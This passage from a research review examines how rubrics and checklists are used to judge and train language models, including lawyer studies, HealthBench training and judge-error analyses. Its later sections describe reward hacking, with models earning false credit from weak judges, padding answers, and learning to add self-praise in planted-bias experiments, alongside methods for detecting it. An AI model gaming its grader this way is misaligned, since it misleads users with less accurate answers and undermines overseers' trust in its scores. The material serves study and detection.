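The most striking figures against rubrics come from *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), in which 51 lawyers judged work on 30 legal tasks. The AI model Claude Opus 4.6 had written versions of each piece at three levels, prompted to be excellent, good or intermediate in six respects, including precision and depth of analysis. Each lawyer scored the versions with an expert's rubric for some tasks and compared them in pairs without a rubric for others. The rankings from pairwise comparison had an average correlation of 0.908 with the intended order, compared with 0.150 for the rubric scores.

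This is evidence about human judges, and the two correlations exaggerate the difference between the methods because each ranking had only three places and combined the judgements of about 17 lawyers. In individual judgements, the version meant to be better won 66.9% of the time in pairwise comparison and 54.2% with rubrics. Combining votes widens that gap of about 13 points. If 17 people vote independently and each is right 67% of the time, the majority will be right more than 90% of the time, compared with only about 64% if each is right 54% of the time.

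Length accounts for much of the remaining advantage. The version meant to be excellent was longer in 99.3% of the original pairs. Yang and colleagues then had Claude rewrite weaker versions to make them longer than the excellent ones, and asked 12 of the lawyers to judge 300 of the new pairs. The lawyers chose the excellent version 43.7% of the time, down from 70.3% for the original pairs. The researchers estimate that about two-thirds of the excellent versions' advantage over chance was associated with length. Longer legal work may be more thorough, so favoring it may not be entirely bias. But the result is only weak evidence that pairwise comparison captures quality that rubrics miss.

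The experiment also changed two things at once, because the lawyers who compared pairs had no rubric. *SoK* (2026), a review of research on grading legal answers, reports that on US law exams a judge that compared pairs with the rubric did as well as ordinary rubric grading. It also objects that the prompts raised or lowered all six qualities together. Real legal answers often differ in which issues they cover, and a rubric is better suited to catching those differences.

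Like the lawyers, all eight AI judges that Yang and colleagues tested recognized the intended quality more often in pairwise comparison than with rubrics. The lawyers were also faster with pairwise comparison, taking a median of 1.9 minutes per judgement compared with 4.7 with a rubric. However, pairwise comparison doesn't show what an answer missed.

### Using a list only when the judge is unsure

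A judge that keeps reaching the same verdict may not need a checklist. In *Are Checklists Really Useful for Automatic Evaluation of Generative Tasks?*, Furuhashi, Nakayama and colleagues (2025) had eight models judge each case ten times without one, then added a checklist only where the verdicts conflicted. For example, if a judge preferred the first answer nine times out of ten, its verdict could stand, but a six-to-four split might call for a checklist. GPT-4o wrote the checklists in six different ways.

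On 885 pairs of answers, some of them designed to mislead AI judges, selective use of checklists brought a statistically significant improvement in 20 of the 48 combinations of judge and checklist type. For several judges, it beat both always using a checklist and never using one. Never using a checklist gave the worst results for six of the eight judges. The researchers tried five cut-offs for how much disagreement should trigger a checklist, which gave selective use several chances to outperform the alternatives.

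When the judges instead scored single answers from 1 to 5, using checklists selectively brought no significant improvement in any of the 48 combinations. The answers came from the same collection that Huynh and colleagues used for instruction-following. The experts who scored them often disagreed, with a correlation of only 0.35 between their scores on the easier half, so there may have been no clear standard for a checklist to help the judges meet.

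### Why no fixed list suits every purpose

Some researchers argue that fixed lists are bound to fail. Gupta, Shandilya and colleagues (2024), in *CARMO*, proved that for any finite set of criteria $c_1,\dots,c_n$, there is some measure of quality $R$ that no weighted sum of the criteria can predict:

$$\min_{\alpha,\beta}\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\big(R-\sum_{i=1}^{n}\alpha_i c_i-\beta\big)^2\Big]=\mathrm{Var}(R)$$

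The left side is the average squared error of the best possible weighted sum of the criteria, with weights $\alpha_i$ and a constant $\beta$. The right side is the error from ignoring the criteria and always guessing the average quality. The two are equal, so using the criteria in a weighted sum does not reduce the error.

Sadler's point that the criteria for an essay can interact shows how this can happen. Suppose the criteria are a confident tone and strong evidence, and that equal numbers of essays have both, only the tone, only the evidence, or neither. Suppose also that an essay counts as good if its tone suits its evidence, meaning it has both or neither. Then half the confident essays are good, and so are half the hesitant ones, half of those with strong evidence and half of those with weak evidence. No weighting of the two criteria can pick out the good essays, but a third criterion,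 "the tone suits the evidence", would do it perfectly.

The proof works because $R$ can be chosen after the criteria, even if the resulting idea of quality is strange. It shows that no list suits every possible purpose, but not that a list written for one purpose will fail. The same argument applies to a list written for a single prompt, as long as there are enough different possible answers, so it doesn't prove that tailored lists are better either.

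Gupta and colleagues say that their results offer insight "rather than a theoretical refutation of their performance in complex real-world settings". Chen and colleagues go further, concluding that as tasks become more varied, the chance that a fixed rubric, however carefully designed, stays aligned with real quality approaches zero. The theorem can't support this conclusion because it doesn't address how likely different tasks or measures of quality are. Gupta and colleagues' experiments are better evidence for tailored lists. Using criteria that a model wrote for each question, their judge beat the previous best result of its kind on RewardBench, another set of answer pairs, by 2.1%.

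### Conditions for a useful list

Experts' lists probably work better because experts recognize which requirement decides whether an answer is good. Making criteria more specific doesn't replace that knowledge. In *RubricBench*, 14% of the models' criteria were strict about something the user hardly needed, compared with 8% of the experts'. Specific criteria can still help if they concern the right things. In Furuhashi and colleagues' experiments, checklists written with possible answers in mind worked well for GPT-4o, both when comparing pairs and when scoring single answers, although no type of checklist was best for every judge.

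A list should also work better when a judge can check each requirement separately. With experts' lists, the judge DeepSeek-v3.2 was right on 93% of the coding pairs in *RubricBench* but only 80% of the general chat pairs, where quality is harder to break into parts. The evidence for this is limited, because none of these experiments varied how separable quality was while keeping everything else the same. Huynh and colleagues' judges also did no better with a checklist on instruction-following, even though that task seems ideal for one.

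Even good criteria can mislead if the judge combines them badly. One judge in *RubricBench* noticed that both answers failed an essential requirement, then chose the one that met four of the five criteria. In *JudgmentBench*, GPT-5.4's penalties for errors cancelled out the extra points that better work had earned. Its rankings improved substantially when Yang and colleagues removed those penalties, but removing the lawyers' penalties made little difference.

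Overlapping criteria add less information than their number suggests. If $m$ criteria are equally informative and the errors of any two have a correlation of $\rho$, Shen and colleagues' analysis implies that together they are worth only

$$\frac{m}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent criteria. With a correlation of 0.5, ten criteria are worth 1.8 independent ones, and twenty are worth 1.9. Shen and colleagues therefore gave less weight to criteria that overlapped. This raised GPT-4o's accuracy on JudgeBench from 70.0% with equal weights to 73.3%, a small gain compared with the 14 points by which the equally weighted lists had already beaten no list. As in the admissions formulas that Dawes studied, choosing what to look for mattered more than choosing the weights.

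## When checklists improve what a model writes

A checklist that helps a judge recognize good answers may be a poor guide for training, because training favours whatever raises the score. Researchers therefore train a model on checklist scores and then test what it writes in three ways. The same model can look much better on one kind of test than on another.

### Three kinds of test

In the most common test, a language model checks answers to new prompts against the same sort of rubric used in training. A second test uses questions with known answers, such as multiple-choice exams. In a third, people compare answers from the model before and after training and say which they prefer overall. Sometimes a language model makes this comparison instead, which is cheaper but less convincing.

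Tests with known answers and human preference are better evidence of improvement than scores on new rubrics, because they can expose habits that only raise rubric scores. Suppose a model learns to list every possible cause of a symptom because many medical rubrics give a point for naming the right one. New rubrics will reward the same habit, so the model's score will rise even on unfamiliar questions, whether or not patients get better advice. A multiple-choice exam gives no credit for a long list, and a doctor reading the answer can object to it even if no criterion mentions length.

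These tests have weaknesses too. Exams mostly measure knowledge, so a model that has learned to explain things clearly may not score any higher. People can mistake length for quality, as the lawyers in *JudgmentBench* seem to have done. A gain is most convincing when it appears on different kinds of test.

### Rubrics written from reference answers

One of the medical questions in Gunjal and colleagues' training set asks how much sodium bicarbonate a 65 kg man with severe acidosis should get in the first four hours. The reference answer calculates a total of 780 milliequivalents but recommends starting with about 150, because correcting the acidity too fast is risky. A language model wrote seven criteria from this answer. The two essential criteria are using the right formula and recommending about 150 to start. With that list, even a judge with little medical knowledge can catch an answer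 that recommends the full 780.

The researchers used such rubrics to train Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. For comparison, they trained the same model on the judge's ratings from 1 to 10, given without any criteria. The best rubric-trained models, for which the judge read the rubric and then gave one rating, scored up to 31% higher on HealthBench and 7% higher on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice test of advanced science. These gains are relative, so a 7% gain would raise a score of 35% to about 37.5%.

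The HealthBench gain is larger than the GPQA-Diamond gain, but it is weaker evidence. Although physicians wrote HealthBench's criteria, GPT-4o-mini was the judge in both training and testing, so a model could have scored well by learning what that judge rewards rather than by giving better answers. The GPQA-Diamond gain can't be explained this way.

The plain rating was also a weak baseline, because its judge was not given a reference answer. A second experiment by Gunjal and colleagues helps separate the effect of the rubric from that of the reference answer. They trained models on about 3,500 HealthBench prompts and tested them on 1,000 others.

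| What the model learned from | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Imitating experts' answers | 20.4% |
| Judge's plain rating | 23.9% |
| Judge's rating against a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Model-written rubric, no reference answer | 32.0% |
| Human-written rubric | 34.8% |
| Model-written rubric, with reference answer | 35.9% |

Compared with a plain rating, giving the judge either a reference answer or a rubric written without one raised the score by about 8 points, and giving it a rubric based on the reference answer raised the score by 12. So rubrics help, but much of their advantage over a plain rating comes from telling the judge what a good answer contains. Gunjal and colleagues write that even their weakest rubric method "significantly surpasses" the rating against a reference answer, but the 0.3-point difference is too small to support that.

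Human-written rubrics did no better than the best model-written ones. In *RubricBench*, however, experts' rubrics made judges far more accurate than models' rubrics did. The models in *RubricBench* had to write their rubrics without a reference answer, which may explain the difference.

The researchers also tried using the same four criteria for every prompt, asking whether the answer was correct, complete, concise and useful. This worked less well than rubrics written for each prompt, because generic criteria don't cover what a particular question requires or where answers to it tend to go wrong. Asking a weak judge whether an answer is "correct" also leaves it with the same problem as before. Cutting the tailored rubrics down to their essential criteria also lowered the HealthBench score, from 37.2% to 34.9%.

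### Checklists taken from the user's instructions

Many requests have no reference answer, but readers can infer a good deal about what the user wants from the request itself. In *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*, Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues (2025) made checklists for 130,000 requests that people had sent to chatbots. For each request, four small models wrote answers of varying quality. A larger model, Qwen2.5-72B, then listed the ways an answer could fail, turned them into yes-or-no questions, and gave each question a weight from 0 to 100.

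The same large model scored answers on each question 25 times, from 0 to 100, and the researchers averaged the scores. Language models are bad at counting, so for requirements such as using the letter R at least three times, the model also wrote a small program to check the answer. The score for that question was then the average of the program's result and the model's score.

One request was to translate "Hello how are you doing?" into Spanish. Without a checklist, the judge gave 100 to both a good translation and a jumble of several languages. With a checklist of two questions, whether the text was in Spanish and whether it was an accurate and complete translation, the judge gave the good translation 95 and the jumble 0. The program gave both answers full marks, so it didn't help here.

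The researchers had Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct write two answers to each request and kept the 40% of pairs that differed most on at least one checklist question. They then used direct preference optimization to train the model to favor the higher-scoring answer in each pair. In early trials the model sometimes wrote an overview of an answer instead of the answer, so the researchers added a requirement to every checklist that the answer address the request directly and in a suitable tone.

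| Feedback used in training | FollowBench | InFoBench | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 71.4 | 78.1 | 51.3 | 33.5 |
| Same judge without checklists | 70.3 | 76.1 | 51.0 | 28.8 |
| Skywork reward model | 69.5 | 82.0 | 55.1 | 44.8 |
| Checklists | 75.3 | 84.1 | 54.6 | 36.2 |

Viswanathan and colleagues report that checklists produced relative gains of 5.4% on FollowBench, 6.9% on InFoBench and 6.4% on Arena-Hard, although the gain calculated from their InFoBench scores is 7.7%. FollowBench and InFoBench measure how many of a request's requirements an answer meets, so they are similar to the checklists used in training. Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval measure how often an AI judge prefers the model's answer to one from GPT-4. The Arena-Hard gain was 5.6 points when the scoring corrected for style and 3.3 when it didn't, so fancier formatting probably doesn't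 explain the gain.

The second row is the fairest comparison, because the judge and scoring procedure were nearly the same and only the checklists were missing. Training on those scores made the model slightly worse on all four tests, so the improvement came from the checklists.

The paper's title is too broad, though. Training with Skywork, a reward model that predicts which answers people prefer, produced a model that did better than the checklist-trained one on both overall comparisons, by a wide margin on AlpacaEval. But it got worse on FollowBench and on IFEval, in which programs check requirements such as format, while the checklist-trained model improved on every test. The checklist-trained model's IFEval average rose only from 77.3 to 78.6, and the researchers warn that small differences on that test are probably noise.

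Skywork was also much better than the checklists at predicting which of two answers people had preferred, so the method that better predicted preferences did not always produce the better model when used for training. Viswanathan and colleagues think checklists make a model attend to the whole request. A user who asks for five things may like a fluent answer that covers four of them, but a checklist will still show that the fifth is missing.

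### Research plans that experts preferred

The best human evidence comes from *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (Goel, Hazra and colleagues, 2025), which trained a model to plan research. A language model read published papers and drew from each one a research goal and ten criteria for a good plan. The model in training, Qwen3-30B, saw only the goal, while a frozen copy of it graded the plans against the criteria. The grader counted a criterion as met only if the part of the plan addressing it also broke none of seven general guidelines, such as being specific and avoiding needless cost. Plans could not exceed 750 words, because they had grown much longer in early trials.

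Twenty-five machine-learning experts then compared plans from the trained and original models for 100 research goals. Three experts judged each pair, with 45 minutes for each comparison. They preferred the trained model's plan 70% of the time. When all three agreed, they chose the trained model's plan in 31 cases and the original model's in 2. The trained model's plans scored an average of 7.89 out of 10, compared with 7.31 for the original model's.

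The improvement was uneven. The experts preferred the trained model's plan 77% of the time for meeting the goal's requirements and 73% for soundness, but only 44% for clarity and 36% for feasibility. Training had made the plans more thorough and more complicated. Goel and colleagues think the frozen copy was bad at recognizing wasted effort, although cost was one of its guidelines.

The experts considered 84% of the criteria necessary for a good plan, but they often disagreed with AI judges about whether a plan met them. For three leading models of 2025, agreement with the experts was only about 0.10 to 0.25 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. When the experts thought a plan failed a criterion, the AI judges agreed at least 89% of the time. When the experts thought it passed, the judges agreed less than half the time.

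Training can work with judges this unreliable partly because the AI judges were mostly stricter than the experts. GRPO compares each score with its group's average, so being equally strict with every plan does no harm. Random errors also partly cancel out over thousands of plans, but errors that consistently favour the same feature remain, which may be why the plans became more complicated.

The evidence outside machine learning is much weaker. Goel and colleagues trained models on medical papers and on papers from other sciences, but no experts judged these models. AI judges using rubrics found relative improvements of 12% to 22%. When the researchers asked the same three judges which plan they preferred overall, two usually chose the trained model's plan, but Claude 4 Sonnet chose it less than 30% of the time in both fields.

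### Letting the model see the list

In the training methods above, only the judge sees the checklist, but researchers have also tried giving it to the model. In early work described by Chen and colleagues, Cook and others (2024) had a model turn each instruction into a yes-or-no checklist, check its own answer against it and revise. The checklists also helped human raters agree with each other. *RubricRefine* (2026), a recent method for AI agents, has a model use a rubric to check code that calls outside tools before running it. It scored 0.10 higher than a method that ran the code and fixed it using error messages, probably because the most common mistakes did not produce useful messages.

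Models are good at using a checklist when they have one. In *Rubric-Guided Self-Distillation*, Rezaei, Mahmoud and colleagues (2026) gave four models the grading rubric along with the question. Qwen2.5-7B's score on medical questions rose from 33% to 78%, and every model gained at least 31 points in both medicine and science. The higher scores show that the models could do much of what the criteria required, but not that their answers were better in any other way.

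Users don't normally supply a rubric, so the model has to keep the benefit after the list is gone. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Exploration Bottleneck*, approached this much as a teacher might, by giving help at first and then withdrawing it. Their method addresses a weakness of GRPO, which can only reinforce good answers that the model happens to write. Seeing some criteria makes good answers more likely. The share of the rubric shown for answer $i$ in a group of $G$ is

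$$\lambda_i(t)=\frac{1}{1+e^{\alpha(t-t_0)}}\times\frac{G-i}{G-1}$$

where $t$ is the fraction of training completed, $t_0$ is the point at which the help has fallen by half, and $\alpha$ sets how suddenly it falls. With eight answers and seven criteria, the model at first sees all seven criteria for the first answer, six for the second and none for the eighth. The best settings were $t_0=0.2$ and $\alpha=125$, so the help had almost disappeared a quarter of the way through training. Each update also treated the answer as a response to the question alone, so that the model would learn to write such answers without the list.

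Zhou and colleagues tested two versions of Qwen2.5-7B, one already trained to follow instructions ("Instruct") and one not ("base"). MedQA is a multiple-choice medical exam.

| Training | Instruct, HealthBench | Instruct, MedQA | Base, HealthBench | Base, MedQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23.4 | 61.8 | 8.5 | 55.3 |
| Rubric as reward only | 52.0 | 62.3 | 42.0 | 48.2 |
| Also shown throughout training | 36.8 | 57.9 | 21.7 | 60.3 |
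| Also shown, then withdrawn | 56.4 | 63.5 | 46.3 | 58.2 |

Showing the rubric and then removing it gave the best HealthBench scores for both versions. Leaving it in the prompt throughout gave much smaller gains, probably because the model came to rely on a list it would not have in the test.

The MedQA results are much less impressive. The Instruct version's HealthBench score more than doubled, but its MedQA score rose by less than two points. When the rubric served only as the reward, the base version's HealthBench score rose by 33.5 points while its MedQA score fell by 7.1. A larger model trained with Zhou and colleagues' method beat OpenAI's o3 on HealthBench, by 61.1 to 59.8, but scored 84.8 to o3's 96.0 on MedQA. Some of the HealthBench gain may still be real, since an exam can't test whether a model asks a patient the right questions. But the larger model's higher HealthBench score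 doesn't mean it knew as much medicine as o3.

### Learning from a copy that has seen the list

Rezaei and colleagues removed the judge from training. In their method, called self-distillation, the model writes an answer from the question alone. A frozen copy of the model, which is also given the rubric, then computes the probability of every possible next word at each point in that answer. Training moves the model's probabilities towards the copy's. Suppose an answer to the man with chest pain begins "You should". The model might give "rest" the highest probability as the next word, while the copy favours "call" because the rubric says the answer must recommend emergency care. Training corrects the model at that word, instead of giving the whole answer one score.

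On average, this raised rubric scores by 6.1 points in medicine and 4.9 in science, compared with 5.9 and 4.5 for GRPO with GPT-4o-mini as judge. The researchers treat this as a tie. Their method avoided about a million calls to a judge in the medical training, but GRPO with a stronger judge did better in science. On new questions from the collection used for training, the model kept only about a fifth of the gain from seeing the list in medicine, and about a ninth in science.

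All these scores come from rubrics, so Rezaei and colleagues also had a language model check the medical claims in one model's answers to 300 HealthBench questions. Before training, an answer made about 16 claims, of which 30.5% were false. Self-distillation raised this to 26 claims, with 35.1% false, and GRPO to 38 claims, with 45.1% false. The number of false claims per answer therefore rose from roughly 5 to 9 with self-distillation and to 17 with GRPO. Self-distillation, which used the checklist as an aid, did less damage than GRPO, which used it as a reward, but both made the answers less accurate while raising their rubric scores.

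*Rethinking Reward Supervision* (Gu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar method on questions with known answers. Qwen3-8B improved from 60.6% to 64.5% on GPQA-Diamond, from 69.1% to 70.8% on a test of university-level science problems, and from 90.2% to 90.8% on everyday physical reasoning. Using rubrics only as a reward raised the GPQA-Diamond score to 62.1%, slightly less than the 63.5% from a judge's overall score. These gains are modest, but a model can't get them by writing longer answers or pleasing a judge.

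It is less clear that the criteria caused the improvement. When Gu and colleagues gave the copy a rubric from a different question, the model still reached 63.3% on GPQA-Diamond. Its average over six tests, some of them scored with rubrics, rose from 65.9 to 70.0 with the wrong rubrics and to 70.6 with the right ones. Gu and colleagues suggest that the copy used the reference answer to make up for bad criteria, but they also say it saw only the question and the rubric. Perhaps any list of criteria prompts the copy to answer more carefully. A copy told to take care but given no list would have been a useful comparison.

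## How judges credit criteria that were not met

A judge's mistakes do the most harm in training when they consistently favour one way of writing, as may have happened with the overcomplicated research plans.

Suppose the informative answer to the man with chest pain had also said, "Chest pain can be serious, so don't ignore it." A careless judge might tick the criterion about seeking emergency care, which would raise the answer's score from 0.75 to 1. An answer that told him to call an ambulance and met the other four criteria would also score 1, so training would not favor it over the first answer.

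### Checking the judge against a panel

Mahmoud and colleagues measured how often training rewards this kind of mistake. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on about 12,500 medical prompts and, separately, on about 19,800 science prompts, each with its own rubric. For each subject, they trained once with a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and once with a strong judge, GPT-OSS-120B, keeping everything else the same. Three more capable models from different companies (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) then checked the trained models' answers against the same criteria.

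This panel did not influence training. It used the same rubrics, weights and grading instructions as the judge, so any difference between their scores came from their verdicts on individual criteria. The comparison therefore can't detect a problem with the criteria themselves.

The researchers chose the two judges by testing several candidates on answers the model wrote before training. A false tick here is a criterion that the judge ticked but most of the panel did not.

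| Judge | Agreed with panel, medicine | False ticks, medicine | Agreed with panel, science | False ticks, science |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 82.9% | 10.3% | 75.8% | 19.8% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 92.1% | 4.8% | 92.1% | 5.5% |

GPT-4o-mini judged 83% of the medical criteria correctly, but the untrained model's answers met only about a quarter of them. Out of 100 criteria, then, the judge would correctly tick about 18 and wrongly tick about 10, so roughly a third of its ticks were false before training began. Developers still often use weak judges because they are cheap, and GPT-OSS-120B costs substantially more to run.

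### The exploitation rate

A rising score during training can come from better answers, from more false ticks, or from both. To separate them, Mahmoud and colleagues saved a copy of the model every 25 training steps and had each copy answer the same 300 test prompts. They then looked only at criteria that the judge credited for the latest copy but not for the one before, and asked what share of them the panel rejected. They called this share the exploitation rate:

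$$E(t)=\frac{\sum w\,N(t)\,J(t)}{\sum w\,N(t)}$$

The sums run over every criterion of every test prompt, and $w$ is the criterion's weight. $N(t)$ is 1 if the judge credits the criterion at checkpoint $t$ but did not at the previous one, and $J(t)$ is 1 if all three panel members reject it. Each is 0 otherwise.

An invented example with five criteria shows how this works.

| Weight | Judge, previous checkpoint | Judge, latest checkpoint | Panel members who reject it |
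|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Not met | Met | 3 |
| 4 | Not met | Met | 2 |
| 2 | Not met | Met | 0 |
| 1 | Not met | Met | 0 |
| 3 | Met | Met | 3 |

The first four criteria are newly credited, and their weights add up to 12. The whole panel rejects only the first, which has a weight of 5, so the exploitation rate is 5/12, or 42%. The second criterion doesn't count as a false credit because one panel member accepted it. If two rejections were enough, the rate would be 9/12, or 75%. The last criterion is also a false credit, but it isn't newly credited, so it doesn't enter the calculation.

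### What happened under weak and strong judges

With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the exploitation rate rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. By the end of training, most of what the judge newly credited was work the whole panel marked as missing. The judge's score rose sharply in both subjects, while the panel's rose much less. In medicine, the panel's score rose from about 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250, then fell to 0.36 by step 450.

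When GPT-OSS-120B was the judge, its score and the panel's rose together. The exploitation rate stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend. A better judge therefore prevented most, but not all, of the false credit.

The rate counts only new credits, so a rate of 65% doesn't mean that 65% of the model's total score was false. The rate can also rise without false credits becoming more frequent. If a model has already learned most of what it will learn, few new credits will be genuine, and the judge's errors will make up a larger share of them. That may explain part of the rise in medicine, where the panel's score stopped improving about halfway through training. Even so, the rise would be a good reason to stop training.

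The problem persisted in larger models. Mahmoud and colleagues repeated the medical training under the weak judge with versions of the model with 14 billion and 32 billion parameters, instead of 7 billion. The panel scored the larger models higher, but the exploitation rate for both started near 39% and rose by about 25 percentage points.

HealthBench provides a check that doesn't depend on the panel or on the rubrics used in training. The researchers tested the medical models on 1,000 of its conversations, with GPT-4.1 as the grader. The score of the model trained with the weak judge rose from 0.214 to 0.293 at step 200, then fell to 0.277 by step 450. Mahmoud and colleagues describe this as losing 25% of the gain, but their scores give about a fifth. The model trained with the strong judge reached 0.319 at step 350 and scored 0.316 at the end. The weak judge's model still finished better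 than it started, with about three-fifths of the improvement that the strong judge produced.

### How far to trust the panel

The panel members are language models, so they may make the same mistakes as the judges. Mahmoud and colleagues therefore compared both the panel members and the judges with medical and scientific experts, using about 3,200 expert verdicts in each subject. They measured accuracy with macro-F1, which weights passes and fails equally and is 100 for a perfect grader. In medicine, the panel members scored 79.7 to 80.9, GPT-OSS-120B scored 80.2 and GPT-4o-mini scored 76.3. The science results were similar, except that GPT-4o-mini was slightly further behind, at 74.5.

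By this test, the strong judge was about as good as the panel checking it. When the two disagreed, the panel may often have been wrong, so the 15% to 28% of new credits it rejected could overstate the strong judge's mistakes. Mahmoud and colleagues call their rates lower bounds because they required all three panel members to reject a criterion. The rates are lower bounds only if the members are right when they agree, but their unanimous rejections matched the experts' verdicts no better than a single member's did. The experts also judged answers that older models gave to different prompts, and nobody had trained those models to score well with a judge.

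The finding about the weak judge is more secure, because the experts also found it less accurate and the HealthBench score fell when the panel's score did. But the researchers had enough computing power for only one training run in each setting. Their confidence intervals account for the choice of test prompts but not for random variation in training, so a second run might produce somewhat different rates. The overall rise is unlikely to be a fluke, because the same pattern appeared in two subjects and three model sizes.

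### Three kinds of false credit

Mahmoud and colleagues found 53,447 false credits across the four main runs. For each one, GPT-5.4 read the criterion and the judge's and the panel's explanations for their verdicts, then wrote a sentence on why the judge had gone wrong. The researchers grouped these sentences into three kinds of mistake, and a smaller model sorted the cases.

One of the medical criteria requires an answer to state that the volume of plasma, the liquid part of blood, increases more than red cell mass during pregnancy, which dilutes the blood (hemodilution). A judge could wrongly credit any of the invented answers below with meeting this criterion.

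| Mistake | Share of false credits | What the answer says | Why it falls short |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of the requirement counts as all of it | 36.0% | "Plasma volume increases more than red cell mass." | It leaves out the dilution |
| Something implied counts as stated | 34.6% | "Red cells become less concentrated, even though the body makes more of them." | A reader could work out the reason, but the answer doesn't give it |
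| The right topic counts as the right claim | 29.4% | "Blood volume rises to supply the placenta." | It doesn't compare plasma with red cells |

Most mistakes of the first kind involved a criterion that asked for two things when the answer had only one. These made up 32.9% of all false credits, while lists with too few items made up only about 3%. The judge made these mistakes even though the grading instructions told it to answer "false" if any part of a criterion was missing. The only exception in the instructions was for examples introduced by words such as "including", which an answer did not have to cover in full.

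The second kind includes answers that make a recommendation without the explanation the criterion asks for. Some of these false credits may be harmless. A doctor reading the invented answer about red cells would understand what had happened to the blood, and might think the panel was being pedantic. But a patient may not be able to fill in what is missing. If a criterion requires an answer to say why someone must not stop a medicine suddenly, an answer that says only "keep taking your tablets" doesn't give the patient that reason.

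The third kind is the most worrying because the answer doesn't have to contain any of the required information. In the largest group of these cases, which made up 21.1% of all false credits, the judge checked only whether the answer was about the right subject. In the rest, the judge accepted a related idea instead of the required one. A model can earn such credits by briefly mentioning many subjects, and answers did get longer under the weak judge, becoming 4.1 times as long in medicine and 2.4 times as long in science.

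The weak judge gave about seven times as many false credits as the strong one, but the three kinds appeared in nearly the same proportions. This suggests that some requirements are hard for any model to check, so a better judge will make fewer mistakes of the same kinds. Switching to another judge or combining several may therefore not remove false credit. Rewording the criteria could help with both judges, for example by splitting a two-part requirement into two criteria.

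Another possible explanation is that both judges graded against the same rubrics, and the same models explained and sorted their mistakes. If a third of the criteria had two parts, for instance, any judge would have many chances to overlook one part. The proportions might be quite different with rubrics from another source.

The mix of the judge's mistakes also barely changed during training. The model did not need new tricks, since it could raise its score by writing more of the text that the judge already misread. A nurse who ticks a box for a skipped check on a surgical form usually knows that nobody did it, whereas the AI judge has an explanation for each of its ticks.

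### Finding the problem without another judge

Running three leading models on every criterion at every checkpoint is expensive, and some developers have no better judge than the one they train with. Mahmoud and colleagues proposed a cheaper warning sign, the self-internalization gap, which uses only the model being trained and the rubric.

They first put the rubric in the model's instructions and had it write ten answers to each of 300 test prompts. Next they calculated how probable the model found those answers with the rubric in view, and how probable it found the same answers with only the question. The gap is the average difference:

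$$\Delta=\frac{1}{NK}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{K}\left[\ell_{\text{without}}(o_{ij})-\ell_{\text{with}}(o_{ij})\right]$$

Here $o_{ij}$ is answer $j$ to prompt $i$, $N$ is 300 and $K$ is 10. Each $\ell$ is the average log-probability of an answer's words. Suppose the model gives each word of an answer a probability of 0.50 with the rubric and 0.40 without it. The gap is $\ln 0.40-\ln 0.50$, or −0.22. If the second probability later rises to 0.45, the gap shrinks to −0.11. A gap near zero means the model would write much the same answer from the question alone as it does with the rubric.

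Under the weak judge, the gap shrank until about the middle of training and then stalled or widened, while under the strong judge it kept shrinking to the end. In all four runs, the gap reached its minimum within 100 steps of the panel's peak score. The weak judge's own score did not show this peak, because it kept rising until the end of training or very close to it.

The gap and the panel's score correlated at 0.91 to 0.97 within each run, but any two measures that improve steadily during training will be highly correlated. The match between their turning points is better evidence. It held for the larger models too, with the two points coinciding for the 14-billion-parameter model and falling 75 steps apart for the 32-billion-parameter one.

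The panel's scores for the answers written with the rubric stayed high throughout, at 0.75 to 0.83 in medicine, so the gap is unlikely to have shrunk because those answers got worse and became more like the ordinary ones. Longer answers don't explain the results either, because answers lengthened most under the weak judge, where the gap stopped shrinking.

The gap is a single average, so it can suggest when to stop training but can't identify which criteria the judge is getting wrong. It also doesn't test the rubric itself. Rezaei and colleagues tested a self-distillation method that trains a model to write as if it had seen the rubric, which is close to what the gap measures. The number of false claims in that model's answers went up.

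### Planting a bias in the judge

Mahmoud and colleagues had to infer the judge's errors from a panel that makes errors of its own. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, avoided this by giving a judge a bias that they had chosen. Their system, CHERRL, uses two judges. One scores the answer against its rubric, and the other looks for a particular feature, such as a sentence in which the answer praises itself. The reward in training is

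$$r = r_{\text{clean}} + \alpha b$$

where $r_{\text{clean}}$ is the rubric score, $b$ is 1 if the answer has the feature and 0 if not, and $\alpha$ is the size of the bonus, usually 0.5. An answer with a rubric score of 0.6 that ends by congratulating itself gets 1.1, and so beats a modest answer with a rubric score of 0.9. Because the researchers recorded the two parts separately, they could see when the model began to chase the bonus.

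Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B, a small model, with four different biases on each of two sets of prompts, one from HealthBench and the other from VerInstruct, a collection of detailed instructions. In six of the eight runs, the model learned to exploit the bias, and its rubric score levelled off or fell while its reward kept rising. They defined the start of the hacking as the step when the bonus was clearly raising the average reward and the feature had become common among the highest-scoring answers.

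| Feature that earned the bonus | Prompts | Odds ratio early in training | Hacking began at step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blessings and reassuring phrases | HealthBench | 1.02 | 68 |
| Particular words | HealthBench | 0.91 | 91 |
| Particular words | VerInstruct | 1.09 | 116 |
| A three-part format | VerInstruct | 0.86 | 301 |
| Self-praise | HealthBench | 0.57 | 460 |
| Self-praise | VerInstruct | 0.53 | 478 |

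The odds ratio compares good and poor answers from the first 60 steps, before any hacking. A ratio of 0.53 means that the odds of finding self-praise were about half as high in good answers as in poor ones. Within each set of prompts, the model took longer to exploit features with lower ratios. Wang and colleagues suggest that when a feature often appears in good answers, training reinforces it along with whatever made them good, whereas the low rubric scores of poor answers initially work against features that appear mostly in them. Six runs are too few to establish this as a rule, but if it holds, models would first exploit biases toward the features most typical of good writing.

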